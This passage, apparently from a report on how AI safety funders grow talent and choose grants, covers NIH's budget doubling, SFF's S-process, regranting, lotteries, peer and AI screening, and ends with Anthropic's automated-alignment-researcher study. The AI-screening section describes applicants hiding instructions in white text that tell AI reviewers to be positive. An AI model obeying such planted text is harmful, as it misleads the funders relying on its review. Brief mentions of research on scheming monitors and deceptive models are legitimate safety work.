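Companies can pay for their own staff, while donors pay for much of the research that companies have no reason to fund. Someone who leaves a non-profit that checks companies' safety claims to join an AI company is hard to replace, and can no longer criticise her new employer as freely. Some MATS alumni also end up making AI more capable. In an update to its 2024 survey, MATS listed three who described their work as AI capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most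 of its general abilities, though one combined this with alignment. More than half of the alumni hadn't replied, so the true number may be higher.

Which view is right in a given case depends on whom the company would have hired instead. If it would have filled the job with someone almost as good, its safety work has gained little and the non-profit has lost a researcher. If the job would have stayed empty, or gone to someone who cared less about safety, the gain could be large. Researchers also move the other way, such as the two Coefficient funded when they left a major AI company.

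A funder can use both views without deciding between them. It could ask fellowships to report how many alumni work at each kind of employer and how many of those at companies work on safety, because donors disagree about these distinctions and a single figure for "AI safety" omits them. It could also concentrate on work that companies won't pay for, such as independent testing and policy research, and offer enough pay and job security for experienced people to stay. A donor is unlikely to outbid an AI company, but a promise of three years' salary may persuade someone who would turn down a slightly larger grant for six months.

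### What happened when NIH doubled its budget

Training more people benefits them only if there will be work when they finish. Between 1998 and 2003, the US government roughly doubled the NIH budget, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. The budget then almost stopped growing, and by 2007 inflation in research costs had cut its real value by 10.9%. *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) describes how this affected scientists. The table combines the paper's figures for new and previously funded applicants for NIH's main project grants.

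| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Grants awarded | 6,266 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Success rate of new applicants | 21.3% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Success rate of previously funded applicants | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

By 2006, NIH was making slightly fewer awards than before its budget began to double, and receiving 43% more applications. Applications kept rising after the budget stopped growing, because laboratory heads who feared losing their grants sent in more proposals. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter version of the argument in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that awardees were submitting about two proposals for each award by 2007.

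Young scientists suffered most. During the doubling, laboratories hired many more postdocs, but the number of scientists running a laboratory hardly changed. About three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s went on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30% of those in the 2000s to do so. They also found little sign that the doubling had sped up the growth in publications, though nobody knows how much research there would have been without it.

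They explain the damage with a model that economists use for investment in machinery. Let *K* be the number of research jobs in a year, and δ the share of researchers who leave each year. The number of new people needed that year is

*I* = *K* − (1 − δ) × *K*₋₁,

where *K*₋₁ is the number of jobs the year before. Because *I* depends on how fast *K* is growing, it falls sharply when growth stops, even if no one loses a job.

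Suppose AI safety has 1,000 research jobs and 10% of researchers leave each year. If funders double the number of jobs in three years, they need 433 new people in the first year and 500 in the third. After that, they need only 200 a year to replace those who leave. Fellowships that had grown to supply 500 people a year would be training 300 more than there are openings. If funders instead took ten years, the number needed each year would rise gradually to 290 before falling to 200.

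Freeman and Van Reenen therefore recommend growing slowly. They also argue that fast growth costs more per researcher, since setting up five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as setting up one. But AI safety funders, unlike NIH, have a reason to expand quickly anyway. If the most dangerous period is only a few years away, a researcher who starts in 2035 may be too late to help.

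A MATS fellow also risks less than an NIH postdoc did, because she has given up ten weeks rather than ten years and can usually go back to software or machine learning. But some of those jobs involve making AI more capable, so surplus safety researchers could help with the work that donors were worried about.

The NIH record is a stronger reason to plan for the end of a funding boom than to avoid one. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a little to each grant for the institution to save, so it can keep people on when budgets stop growing. AI safety funders could do this while money is plentiful. They could also base the size of each fellowship cohort on how many people from the last one found research jobs, and publish that number where applicants will see it before they leave their current jobs.

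## Which methods of choosing need less expert time?

A funder that can't hire more grantmakers can get help assessing proposals from people with other jobs, from the applicants, or from software. It can also stop asking reviewers to rank proposals they can't reliably tell apart. Only some of these methods reduce the total work, and the rest move it to someone else.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has run grant rounds since 2019, mostly with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". Each evaluator, called a recommender, draws a curve for each applicant showing how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. The curve usually slopes down, because the first $100,000 might keep a group running while the tenth $100,000 might pay for a better office.

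Software then computes the grants. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), the recommenders take turns, and on each turn the algorithm directs some money to whatever rates highest on that recommender's curves. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much he wants to defer to each one. Everyone can revise their curves after discussion, and the funder can adjust the final amounts.

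Recommenders direct money separately, so an applicant needs one strong supporter rather than a consensus. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Of this, $1,561,000 came from the three recommenders in the Freedom Track, which focused on liberty, and $46,000 from the six in the Main Track. SFF also gives some weight to agreement by adding a simulated recommender that uses the average of everyone's curves. The simulated recommender accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI.

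One enthusiast can also direct money to a project that others think is harmful, so Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the rounds, can refuse to handle a grant. In 2026, it asked a panel of nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). SFC first gave recommenders the impression that the panel could veto grants, then said its opinions were only advisory. The panel includes the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, which both received SFF recommendations in 2025. They know the field well but may be judging groups that compete with them for money.

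The 2026 main round was large but slow. Applications closed on 22 April and SFF published its recommendations on 30 September, 23 weeks later. Manifund reports that the recommendations totalled $63.1 million for 114 organisations, more than twice the top of SFF's $14 million to $28 million estimate. Tallinn is providing $34.1 million and Dustin Moskovitz $29.0 million. The Freedom Track directed $31.2 million, although SFF had expected it to direct $2 million to $4 million. SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion and delays, and that SFC had not made some grants that evaluators recommended.

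The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes faster grants between rounds through about 40 "speculators", who each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Their grants also act as a first filter, since over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. SFF can also reuse its evaluations to advise other donors. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) contains more recommendations, which those donors could act on without starting a new review.

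### Splitting the cost of a grant

*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) announces a platform that makes a similar process available to more funders. Participants submit a funding order, which lists what they would fund first, up to what amount, and what they would fund next. Funders can list projects, or evaluators whose choices they want to follow. When several participants want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets.

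Suppose Ana has $600,000 and Ben has $300,000. Ana wants an evaluations lab to have $450,000, then an interpretability team to have $300,000. Ben wants a policy group to have $150,000, then the lab to have $300,000, then the interpretability team to have $150,000.

They both want the lab to have its first $300,000, so Ana pays two-thirds of that and Ben one-third. Ana pays the next $150,000 alone. They split the interpretability team's first $150,000 in the same proportions, and Ana again pays the rest.

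| | Ana pays | Ben pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations lab | $350,000 | $100,000 | $450,000 |
| Interpretability team | $250,000 | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| Policy group | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| **Total** | **$600,000** | **$300,000** | **$900,000** |

If they had each worked down their own list without talking, Ana would have given the lab $450,000 and Ben would have given it another $150,000. The lab would have received more than either of them wanted, and the interpretability team would have received half the amount shown in the table.

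Ben could take advantage of this system by leaving the lab off his list. Ana would then pay the lab's whole $450,000, and Ben would have another $100,000 for the policy group. The interpretability team would lose $100,000. The platform makes this harder to hide by showing evaluators' orders to other participants by default. Funders can also respond whenever someone changes an allocation, and a round ends only when every funder approves the result.

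Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct and the platform takes 3%, with discounts for large funders. Habryka tells new evaluators to expect at least 40 to 50 hours of work at first, then 20 to 30 hours per round. If the 15 evaluators in the first round each worked 40 to 50 hours, they would direct its expected $45 million at $60,000 to $75,000 per hour of their work. A full-time grantmaker who moves the $31 million to $62 million a year estimated earlier directs about $15,500 to $31,000 per hour. The real difference is smaller, because many evaluators work longer than the minimum and the platform's staff read every application first.

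Lightcone Commons saves more time than SFF because it drops some of SFF's requirements. SFF recommenders have to skim every application, and at least one recommender investigates each one. Evaluators on Lightcone Commons can skip meetings and ignore subjects they don't know, so an unusual proposal might get nothing beyond a star rating from the staff. The 2% fee also rewards evaluators for persuading funders to follow their recommendations, whether or not the grants they recommend turn out well.

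Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026, and recommendations were due around 23 October. By 1 November, the platform had not published a list of grants, although the prediction-market company Manifold Markets said it had been awarded $275,000. The expected total, which was $15 million to $25 million at launch, had risen to about $45 million. The platform now aims for monthly rounds, which Habryka hopes will cut the average wait to two or three weeks.

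Some applicants can get money sooner from a "direct grantor", someone a funder trusts to make grants alone. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the evaluators in the next round also fund it, the first $10,000 from that round refills the grantor's budget. The grantor can therefore take more risks on urgent projects, because the budget shrinks only when the other evaluators choose not to fund a project.

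### Regranting

In regranting, the funder has to judge only the regrantors, not every project. SFF's speculators and Lightcone's direct grantors are both regrantors, and Manifund has run a smaller and more public version since 2023.

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million. In the cycle from spring 2025 to summer 2026, they made 146 grants from a budget of $2.1 million, averaging about $14,000 each. For grants that small, a committee review could easily cost more than it saved. Manifund says grants can go out within days. It also hosts the $500,000 Falcon Fund, led by the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch, which aims to make decisions in about a week.

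Regrantors can use what they already know from their own work. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, asked the research group Forethought to apply and then gave it $200,000. Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave Forethought $100,000, saying that its work had influenced his own. Both are in a good position to judge whether Forethought's ideas are useful to researchers, so they would need little time to investigate.

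Regrantors may also mostly fund people they know. The eight largest projects received over half the money in this cycle, and some, such as Lightcone Infrastructure, were already well known. Marius Hobbhahn gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of what he had left, although he had meant to fund individuals studying whether AI systems scheme against their developers. Other regrantors hardly used the programme, and two of the 14 active in this cycle gave only $100 each.

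Manifund publishes regrantors' reasons, which makes it easier to spot a conflict of interest. Lauren Mangla, for example, disclosed that her employer was working with Lightcone when she gave it $50,000. But she still made the decision alone. A funder could let regrantors decide small grants immediately and ask for a second signature on grants that are large or involve a conflict.

### Public review

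Manifund also lets anyone post a proposal for donors and other readers to comment on. Several people may each know one relevant fact, for example that another team has already tried the idea. Public comments can save a grantmaker from having to find these people, and other funders can read the same discussion.

A related project, grantmaking.ai, ran a $1 million round that closed in July 2026. Manifund reports that the round received 581 applications and screened out 143. Reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received grants averaging about $30,000, which is 5.7% of all applications and 36% of those endorsed. Funding all 91 at the same average would have cost $2.8 million, so endorsement alone couldn't determine who got the money. By November, the organisers had published a retrospective but not announced a second round.

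The reviewing was useful beyond that round because Lightcone Commons imported recent applications from grantmaking.ai and Manifund, so applicants got a second chance without writing a new proposal.

Public review is a poor fit for applications that need to stay confidential. A team studying how to steal a model's weights can't safely publish its plan, and a researcher may not want her employer to know that she is seeking funding so she can leave. Popular applicants also attract more comments, and readers may repeat each other's opinions. A platform could hide comments until a deadline, but readers then couldn't correct each other.

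### Where to use a lottery

A partial lottery is a simpler way to choose among applications that reviewers have already approved. The argument for it is that reviewers' scores are unreliable, so debating the exact order of applications near the funding line wastes time.

The Swiss National Science Foundation has used lotteries since 2021 for proposals close to the funding cutoff. It uses a statistical model that adjusts for harsh reviewers and estimates a range of plausible ranks for each proposal. It funds proposals whose range is clearly above the cutoff, rejects those clearly below it, and can draw lots among those whose range crosses it.

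The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, uses a wider lottery for its small research grants. Since 2022, reviewers have only had to decide whether each proposal is good enough, not rank the good ones, and every proposal that passes enters the draw. The academy has reported more applications and a more diverse group of winners, but without a comparison group it can't tell how much of this the lottery caused.

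Even unreliable scores contain some information, as people who object to lotteries point out. How much of it a lottery wastes depends on which proposals the funder enters in the draw. Suppose the funder can support 20 of 100 proposals and has three reviews of each. If one review has a reliability of 0.2, the average of three has a reliability of 0.43. This table gives the expected quality of the funded projects, in standard deviations above the average applicant, assuming that quality and scores are normally distributed.

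| How the funder chooses 20 of 100 | Expected quality |
|---|---|
| Funds the top 20 by score | 0.92 |
| Funds the top 15, draws 5 from the next 10 | 0.90 |
| Funds the top 10, draws 10 from the next 20 | 0.86 |
| Draws 20 from the top 40 | 0.63 |
| Draws 20 from all 100 | 0 |

A lottery limited to proposals near the funding cutoff loses very little of the benefit of review. A lottery among the whole top 40 loses almost a third of it, so a funder should do this only if it saves a lot of reviewing or the grants are small.

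The lottery saves time only if it replaces other work, such as a long meeting about the last few places. If the funder already has the scores, it could use them instead. It could also get three more reviews of the ten borderline proposals. If the reviewers were independent, the expected quality of the last five grants would be about 0.86, compared with 0.55 under a lottery.

If each extra review takes two hours and an hour is worth $1,500, as in the earlier example, those 30 reviews cost $90,000. If the five grants are $500,000 each, that is 3.6% of the grant money and probably worth paying. If they are $30,000 each, it is 60%, and the funder should draw lots instead.

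Lotteries also help a funder learn what its grants achieve. The winners and losers of a draw differ only by chance, so comparing them later gives a much less biased estimate of a grant's effect than comparing applicants who scored above and below a cutoff. With five winners a round, a funder would need to run many rounds or pool its results with other funders.

A lottery may not save applicants much time. New Zealand's Health Research Council draws lots for its Explorer grants, and most applicants who answered a survey said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent applying. They still had to pass a quality check. A funder also needs to remove harmful projects before the draw, and to limit each team to one entry so that people don't submit several versions of the same idea.

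### Letting applicants review each other

In distributed review, every applicant must score a few of the other proposals, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications. If grantmaking.ai's 581 applicants had each reviewed five proposals, every proposal would have had five reviews without staff reading any of them. At half an hour per review, each applicant would have spent two and a half hours.

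Together, though, they would have spent about 1,450 hours, compared with 581 if two staff members had each spent half an hour on every application. Distributed review uses more time in total, but takes it from people who are less scarce than grantmakers. It makes most sense when applicants know the subject well. In a call aimed at newcomers, many reviewers would not know whether an idea was new.

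Astronomers have used distributed review for years to allocate telescope time. The Gemini Observatory uses it for a monthly call, and the ALMA telescope in Chile asks applicants to rank ten other proposals. The European Southern Observatory tried it alongside its normal panels and found that applicants agreed with each other about as much as panel members did before meeting. Telescope proposals are short and come from trained astronomers, so proposals to an open AI safety call may be harder to review.

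Letting applicants choose which proposals to fund can be slow. Nilsen and Shakya (2024) describe how the Climate Justice Resilience Fund let 175 applicants from 49 countries collectively choose among their own proposals. The process lasted from April to November and was difficult to run. The fund also wanted to give communities more power over its money, which can justify a slow process, but a funder that mainly wants to save time needs a simpler one.

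Applicants may give their rivals low scores, which matters most in a small call. If ten people apply and each scores five others, one dishonest reviewer can mark down more than half of the competition, compared with fewer than 1% if 581 people apply. In 2013, the US National Science Foundation tried to discourage dishonesty by giving applicants a small bonus if their scores agreed with other people's. But this also discourages honest reviewers from supporting unusual ideas.

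A better protection is to split applicants into two groups, give each group its own budget, and have each group score only the other's proposals. Applicants then can't improve their own chances by marking others down. Friends in different groups could still trade favours, so software should assign reviews at random, without assigning anyone a colleague's proposal.

In distributed review, applicants score each other's proposals, and no scoring rule prevents them from copying ideas. AI safety researchers often work on the same few problems, and some proposals contain details that would help an attacker. Distributed review therefore works better when applicants see only short summaries and staff read the sensitive parts.

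### Screening with AI

AI safety funders already use AI at several points in their reviews. Coefficient's filter for Project Tailwind rejects some submissions automatically. Lightcone Commons instead shows evaluators a score from Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and gives them AI tools and a budget for running language models. A commenter on Habryka's post says SFF used AI in five to ten ways in 2026, including to suggest improvements to recommenders' notes.

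Using AI to help an evaluator is less risky than letting it reject applicants, because the evaluator can notice its mistakes. In 2025, the machine-learning conference ICLR gave randomly chosen reviewers AI feedback on their draft reviews, and roughly a quarter of those who received it revised their reviews. This feedback doesn't save reviewers time, but it may make each review more useful.

AI can save a lot of time only if it rejects proposals that nobody then reads. Suppose a funder receives 800 applications, of which 80 are good enough to fund, and AI rejects half of all applications, including 5% of the good ones. If two people would otherwise have spent half an hour each on every rejected application, the funder saves 400 hours and loses four good proposals. If it has money for only 60 grants, it still has 76 good proposals to choose from, so its loss may be small. But four applicants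 have still been wrongly rejected, and their proposals may be the most unusual.

To check the AI, the funder could run it on 60 proposals funded in earlier rounds. An AI that wrongly rejects 5% of good proposals would have a 95% chance of rejecting at least one of them. The funder would learn less by reading a random tenth of the 400 rejected applications. There is about a two-thirds chance that none of the four good ones would be among those 40, so the funder could easily conclude that the AI makes no mistakes.

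Agreement with past decisions isn't enough, because an AI that copies them will also copy any bias against policy researchers or people who write awkward English. The funder should therefore also test the AI on proposals that succeeded elsewhere after the funder rejected them, and compare the AI's error rates across countries and topics. It could also rewrite some proposals in a different style and check that the AI's decisions stay the same.

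Applicants can try to manipulate an AI reviewer. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found research papers with instructions for AI reviewers to be positive, hidden in white or tiny text. A funder can remove hidden text before the AI reads a proposal, but it is harder to stop applicants from using the same model to revise their proposals until they get a high score. AI screening works best for simple checks whose results can't easily be changed by polishing the proposal, such as whether the project is within the call's scope or the budget is over the limit.

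Confidentiality is another problem with using AI to review proposals. NIH has banned its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications since 2023, because reviewers can't control where the text goes. An AI safety funder also risks using a company's model to review a proposal to expose a flaw in that company's model. The funder can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though that model may be less capable.

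The table compares the methods as their users have run them, or as this section's examples describe them.

| Method | Reviewer time | Speed | Openness to outsiders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-process at SFF | Part-time recommenders skim every application | 23 weeks in the 2026 main round | Open, but applicants usually need a speculator's support | One enthusiast can fund a harmful project |
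| Lightcone Commons | At least 40 to 50 hours per new evaluator | About two months at first; monthly rounds planned | Open, with a short form | Evaluators may ignore unfamiliar subjects |
| Regranting | One person per grant | Days to weeks | Depends on whom the regrantors know | Little check on favouritism or mistakes |
| Public review | Spread across many readers | Depends on when readers and donors respond | Open to anyone who can publish a plan | Popularity, and unsuitable for sensitive work |
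| Partial lottery | Saves ranking, but not the first check | Fast once that check is done | Helps outsiders who pass the check | Wastes information if the draw is too wide |
| Distributed review | Little for staff, more in total | A month for some telescope calls; seven months at the climate fund | Open, but outsiders must be able to review | Rivals can mark each other down or copy ideas |
| AI screening | Very little per application | Minutes | Cheap to open a call to everyone, but may copy old biases | Hidden errors, manipulation and leaks |

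## Should funders pay for projects, people, organisations or results?

Most of the methods above are for choosing between project proposals, but a funder can instead support a person for several years, fund a whole organisation, pay for finished work or provide computing power. The choice affects what the funder must judge in advance and how freely the grantee can change plans later.

### Projects

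A project grant pays for a specific plan. In spring 2026, for example, Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million for methods to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. A funder that makes project grants assumes it can judge the plan in advance and that the plan will still be right when the money arrives.

Both assumptions are reasonable when the work has a clear product. For example, the Frontier Model Forum announced AI Safety Fund grants to Apollo Research for monitors that spot scheming by AI agents, and to the California Institute of Technology for an AI tool that detects protein-based biological threats. A reviewer who knows the subject can judge whether each team could build its tool and whether anyone needs it.

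Plans that depend on one generation of models are riskier. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that a new model or someone else's result makes a research question obsolete. If a funder takes six months to decide and the project lasts a year, the question has a 40% chance (0.95¹⁸) of still mattering at the end. If the funder decides immediately, the chance rises only to 54%.

Researchers need permission to change the question. For example, three researchers studying how models behave under testing might plan to read the models' written reasoning for signs that the models have detected the test. If the next generation of models no longer writes out its reasoning, that part of the plan won't work, but the team could still do good work with another method.

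According to the science blog Nintil, scientists have often done part of the proposed work before they apply for a grant, and then spend some of the money on other ideas. An AI safety funder could openly allow grantees to pursue other ideas by approving a broad question and asking for a short note whenever the plan changes.

### People

When funders support a person, they mostly judge the researcher and let them choose the questions. The best-known evidence for this approach comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that supports outstanding biomedical scientists. HHMI investigators describe their research only in broad terms. More than 80% have their support renewed, the first review is lenient, and those who fail a review get two years of funding to wind down. The median investigator stays for 16 years.

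*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared these scientists with others who relied on NIH grants, which ran for shorter periods and were harder to renew after a failure. Because HHMI picks people who are already very successful, the study compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, rather than with ordinary NIH grantees.

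The prize winners still had weaker records on average, so Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their publications, NIH funding, career age and similar data. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled HHMI appointees, then compared how the two groups' output changed after the appointments. HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work. An increase in both highly cited and rarely cited papers is what you would expect if scientists with secure funding take more risks.

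Nintil doubts that the effect on top papers is as large as 96%. The 96% comes from a method that Azoulay and colleagues admit is more vulnerable to trends that began before the appointments, and a simpler estimate gives 43%. Selection could explain part of even that smaller effect. HHMI interviews candidates, and the data used to match the two groups explain only 16% of the variation in who was appointed. Among scientists with equally good records, some have been lucky and others are unusually talented. If HHMI's interviewers can tell them apart, the people they choose will go on to write more top papers even if the extra money and freedom make no difference.

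NIH has a similar but shorter scheme, the Pioneer Award, which paid about $700,000 a year for five years. An evaluation that Nintil reviews compared 35 winners with several groups, including similar scientists on ordinary NIH project grants. Experts rated the winners' best papers as more important and innovative. But the same money spread over randomly chosen project grants would have produced about twice as many papers, and usually more citations in total. Long, generous support therefore seems better suited to funders who care mostly about a few outstanding results, as many AI safety funders do, than to those who want a steady supply of useful papers.

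An AI safety funder could copy HHMI's lenient first review and its wind-down money without promising anyone 16 years of funding. Three years of support would give a proven researcher time to abandon a question when new models make it pointless. But HHMI's results are weak evidence about newcomers, because it only appoints people who have already had a big success.

BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* fund people moving into AI safety or biosecurity full-time. According to its *Grants* page, BlueDot has made 84 of these grants, worth $5.3 million in total, or about $63,000 each on average. Applicants with no relevant work to show can submit similar work from another field. BlueDot asks what the money would change, such as letting someone start sooner or work full-time, but doesn't require that the move be impossible without it.

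### Small grants within days

The standard example of quick funding is Fast Grants, which the economist Tyler Cowen, the Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu set up in April 2020 to pay for COVID-19 research. It launched about ten days after they had the idea, according to RealKM (2021). They expected a few hundred applications at most and got 4,000 within a week. Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* reports that 20 referees split up the applications and committed about $21 million to 127 awards within days, an average of $165,000 each. Fast Grants had made more than 260 grants by the end of 2020.

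This speed depended on who could apply. Fast Grants accepted only scientists who ran their own research groups and were already working on COVID-19, so referees could rely on applicants' records and existing laboratories. Only about 3% of the first 4,000 applications succeeded, so a form that took one hour to complete would have taken applicants a combined 31 hours per award. A long form would therefore have wasted a great deal of applicants' time, however quickly the referees decided.

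In a survey of recipients described in Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months, and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. One grant supported SalivaDirect, a successful COVID-19 test from Yale, whose developers couldn't get money from Yale's school of public health in time.

The 64% may be too high, because recipients have a reason to tell a funder that its money mattered, and they can only guess what they would have done without it. By contrast, Nintil reports that 80% of unsuccessful applicants for NIH's Pioneer Award went ahead with at least part of their proposed research, and 24% with all of it. Those applicants weren't dealing with a pandemic and had more time to find other money, so the true figure for Fast Grants could still be well above the 20% of Pioneer applicants who did none of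 the research.

Small, quick grants have also worked outside emergencies. According to the Good Science Project, a study of small exploratory grants at the US National Science Foundation found that one in ten led to transformative results, but staff used these grants less than they could have.

In AI safety, BlueDot gives much smaller amounts to much less experienced people. Its *Rapid Grants* go up to $20,000, and it has made 1,362 of them, totalling $4.3 million. The average is about $3,200, enough for a month of computing, a conference trip or a local workshop. BlueDot wrote in an earlier post that it looks for work in progress and a specific cost holding it up, which a grantmaker can check in minutes. Its current terms also let people apply for time to explore something new.

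Even a full $20,000 grant from BlueDot equals only four months of a MATS fellow's $5,000 monthly stipend, so these grants suit people who have another income or need to test an idea before asking for more. BlueDot also can't send money to some countries, including China and India, where many potential researchers live.

### Organisations

An organisation grant pays for a team and lets its leaders choose the projects. For example, Coefficient's $160 million grant to Geoffrey Irving's Resolution pays for researchers and AI systems to work together on the theory of alignment and on rigorous experiments. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

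Such a large grant saves grantmakers' time. The same money would pay for 320 one-year projects at $500,000 each. If each took 40 hours to investigate, assessing them all would take one person more than six years of full-time work. A large organisation can also build shared tools, employ specialists whom no single project could afford, and offer people jobs that last longer than a year.

Splitting the payment protects the funder if the organisation grows more slowly than planned. If there is a 30% chance that Resolution can't use the extra $52 million well, holding that money back saves an expected $15.6 million. Resolution can still plan to expand because it knows what it must do to get the rest.

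These conditions protect Coefficient from paying for staff who never arrive, but not from paying a full team to pursue a bad idea. An organisation might also lower its standards to meet a hiring condition. Linking later payments to research results would deal with this, but it would make researchers more cautious. Nintil discusses a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and stopping those that show no early promise. It objects that scientists who know their projects might be stopped early won't propose anything that takes long to produce results.

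The bigger risk is locking in one agenda. Once an organisation has hired 50 people to pursue an approach, its leaders and its funder will find it painful to admit that the approach has failed. Resolution reduces this risk a little by aiming either to make progress on alignment or to find evidence of why it is hard, so a negative result would still count. It also plans to regrant a small part of the base to other groups. But Coefficient is its only funder for now, so the whole team is at risk if Coefficient loses confidence.

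FAR.AI has reduced the risk of depending on one funder. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five main supporters, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for a plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. If one of them withdrew, the others might keep most of the staff employed, but FAR.AI has to satisfy several funders who may want different things.

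A funder that wants to back one large team could appoint an outside reviewer in advance to assess the agenda after 18 months. It could also promise wind-down money whatever the reviewer concludes, as HHMI does. Staff could then be more honest about poor results, because they would not lose their pay the next month.

### Results

A funder can avoid judging proposals by paying for work after it is done. A prize goes to the best solution to a problem the funder has announced. Retroactive funding pays for work that turned out to be useful, even if nobody asked for it. The Institute for Progress does something similar with its Launch Sequence plans, buying documents rather than a year of someone's time.

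Finished work is easier to judge than a proposal because reviewers can check the results. But it is still hard to judge, since the NeurIPS committees that disagreed so often were reading finished papers. Prizes work best when everyone accepts the test in advance, such as breaking a safeguard or proving a theorem. Retroactive funding is better for work whose value becomes clear as people use it, such as a free software tool that several safety teams have adopted.

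Paying for results has a serious drawback for people without savings. Suppose that 20 researchers each spend two months competing for a $100,000 prize, and that each needs $5,000 a month to live on. Each spends $10,000 for an average return of $5,000, and 19 of the 20 get nothing. People will mostly enter if they have a salary, think they are much better than the other entrants, or would have done the work anyway. None of these is likely to be true of a newcomer who has just left a job.

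Reimbursement causes a smaller version of the problem, because recipients must pay upfront. BlueDot used to reimburse course participants for project costs, which is fine for a $50 subscription but difficult for someone who needs $5,000 of computing and has no credit card with that limit. BlueDot now pays its Rapid Grants as a single lump sum after the recipient submits a claim.

In principle, an investor could pay a researcher now in return for a share of any later award. But an investor who sees a 30% chance of a $100,000 award won't offer more than $30,000, and has to judge the project in advance to estimate that chance. The funder has then passed the hard part of grantmaking to the investor, who will also want a profit.

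A funder can pay people while they work and still keep some of the benefit of a prize. With the same $100,000, it could give five shortlisted entrants $10,000 each to live on for two months, then award $50,000 to the best. Renewing a good grantee's funding also rewards results, and the grantee has an income while producing them.

### Computing power and access to models

Some researchers have a salary but can't afford to run their experiments. Thinking Machines offers them up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models (training existing models further for a particular purpose). Suggested projects include fine-tuning a model to better defend computer systems, then measuring how much this also helps attackers. Researchers could also look for early signs that a model is learning to game its training, or test how well a model's safeguards hold up when someone tries to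 train them away.

Foresight Institute's 2026 grants combine cash with office space and local computing in San Francisco and Berlin, according to Granted AI, a grant-search site. This is much more useful to independent researchers than computing credits alone, because they also need money for expenses such as rent.

Credits also tie a researcher to the provider's products. This doesn't matter for a study of open-weight models that would have used Tinker anyway, but a team that wants to compare models from five companies needs cash. The company also decides which questions to support. Thinking Machines invites research on how dangerous open-weight models could become after release, even though it publishes such models itself.

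Some research questions require access that an ordinary grant can't buy. For example, a researcher can study a company's partly trained model only if the company agrees. Funders can help by negotiating access for several grantees at once or by paying for the secure equipment that a company demands.

### What if AI does more of the research?

The right amount to spend on computing depends partly on how much research AI can do. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used agents built on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, such as deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests.

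For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one high-end chip, and shared the results. They could not copy a stronger model's answers or train on the tests. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

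The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of three to five of these scores. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product, so a method that closes 60% of the gap on two tests but makes no progress on a third scores zero. This pushes agents towards methods that change behaviour generally. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

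The agents improved all ten behaviours. The top method for each also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each developing 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

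The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues say. The humans had one attempt and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each AI score is the best of about 150 attempts and so includes some luck. An earlier experiment by Anthropic gave people a better chance. Two of its researchers spent seven days refining methods for training a strong model with help from a weaker one, and recovered 23% of the possible performance. Agents reached 97% after another five days and 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

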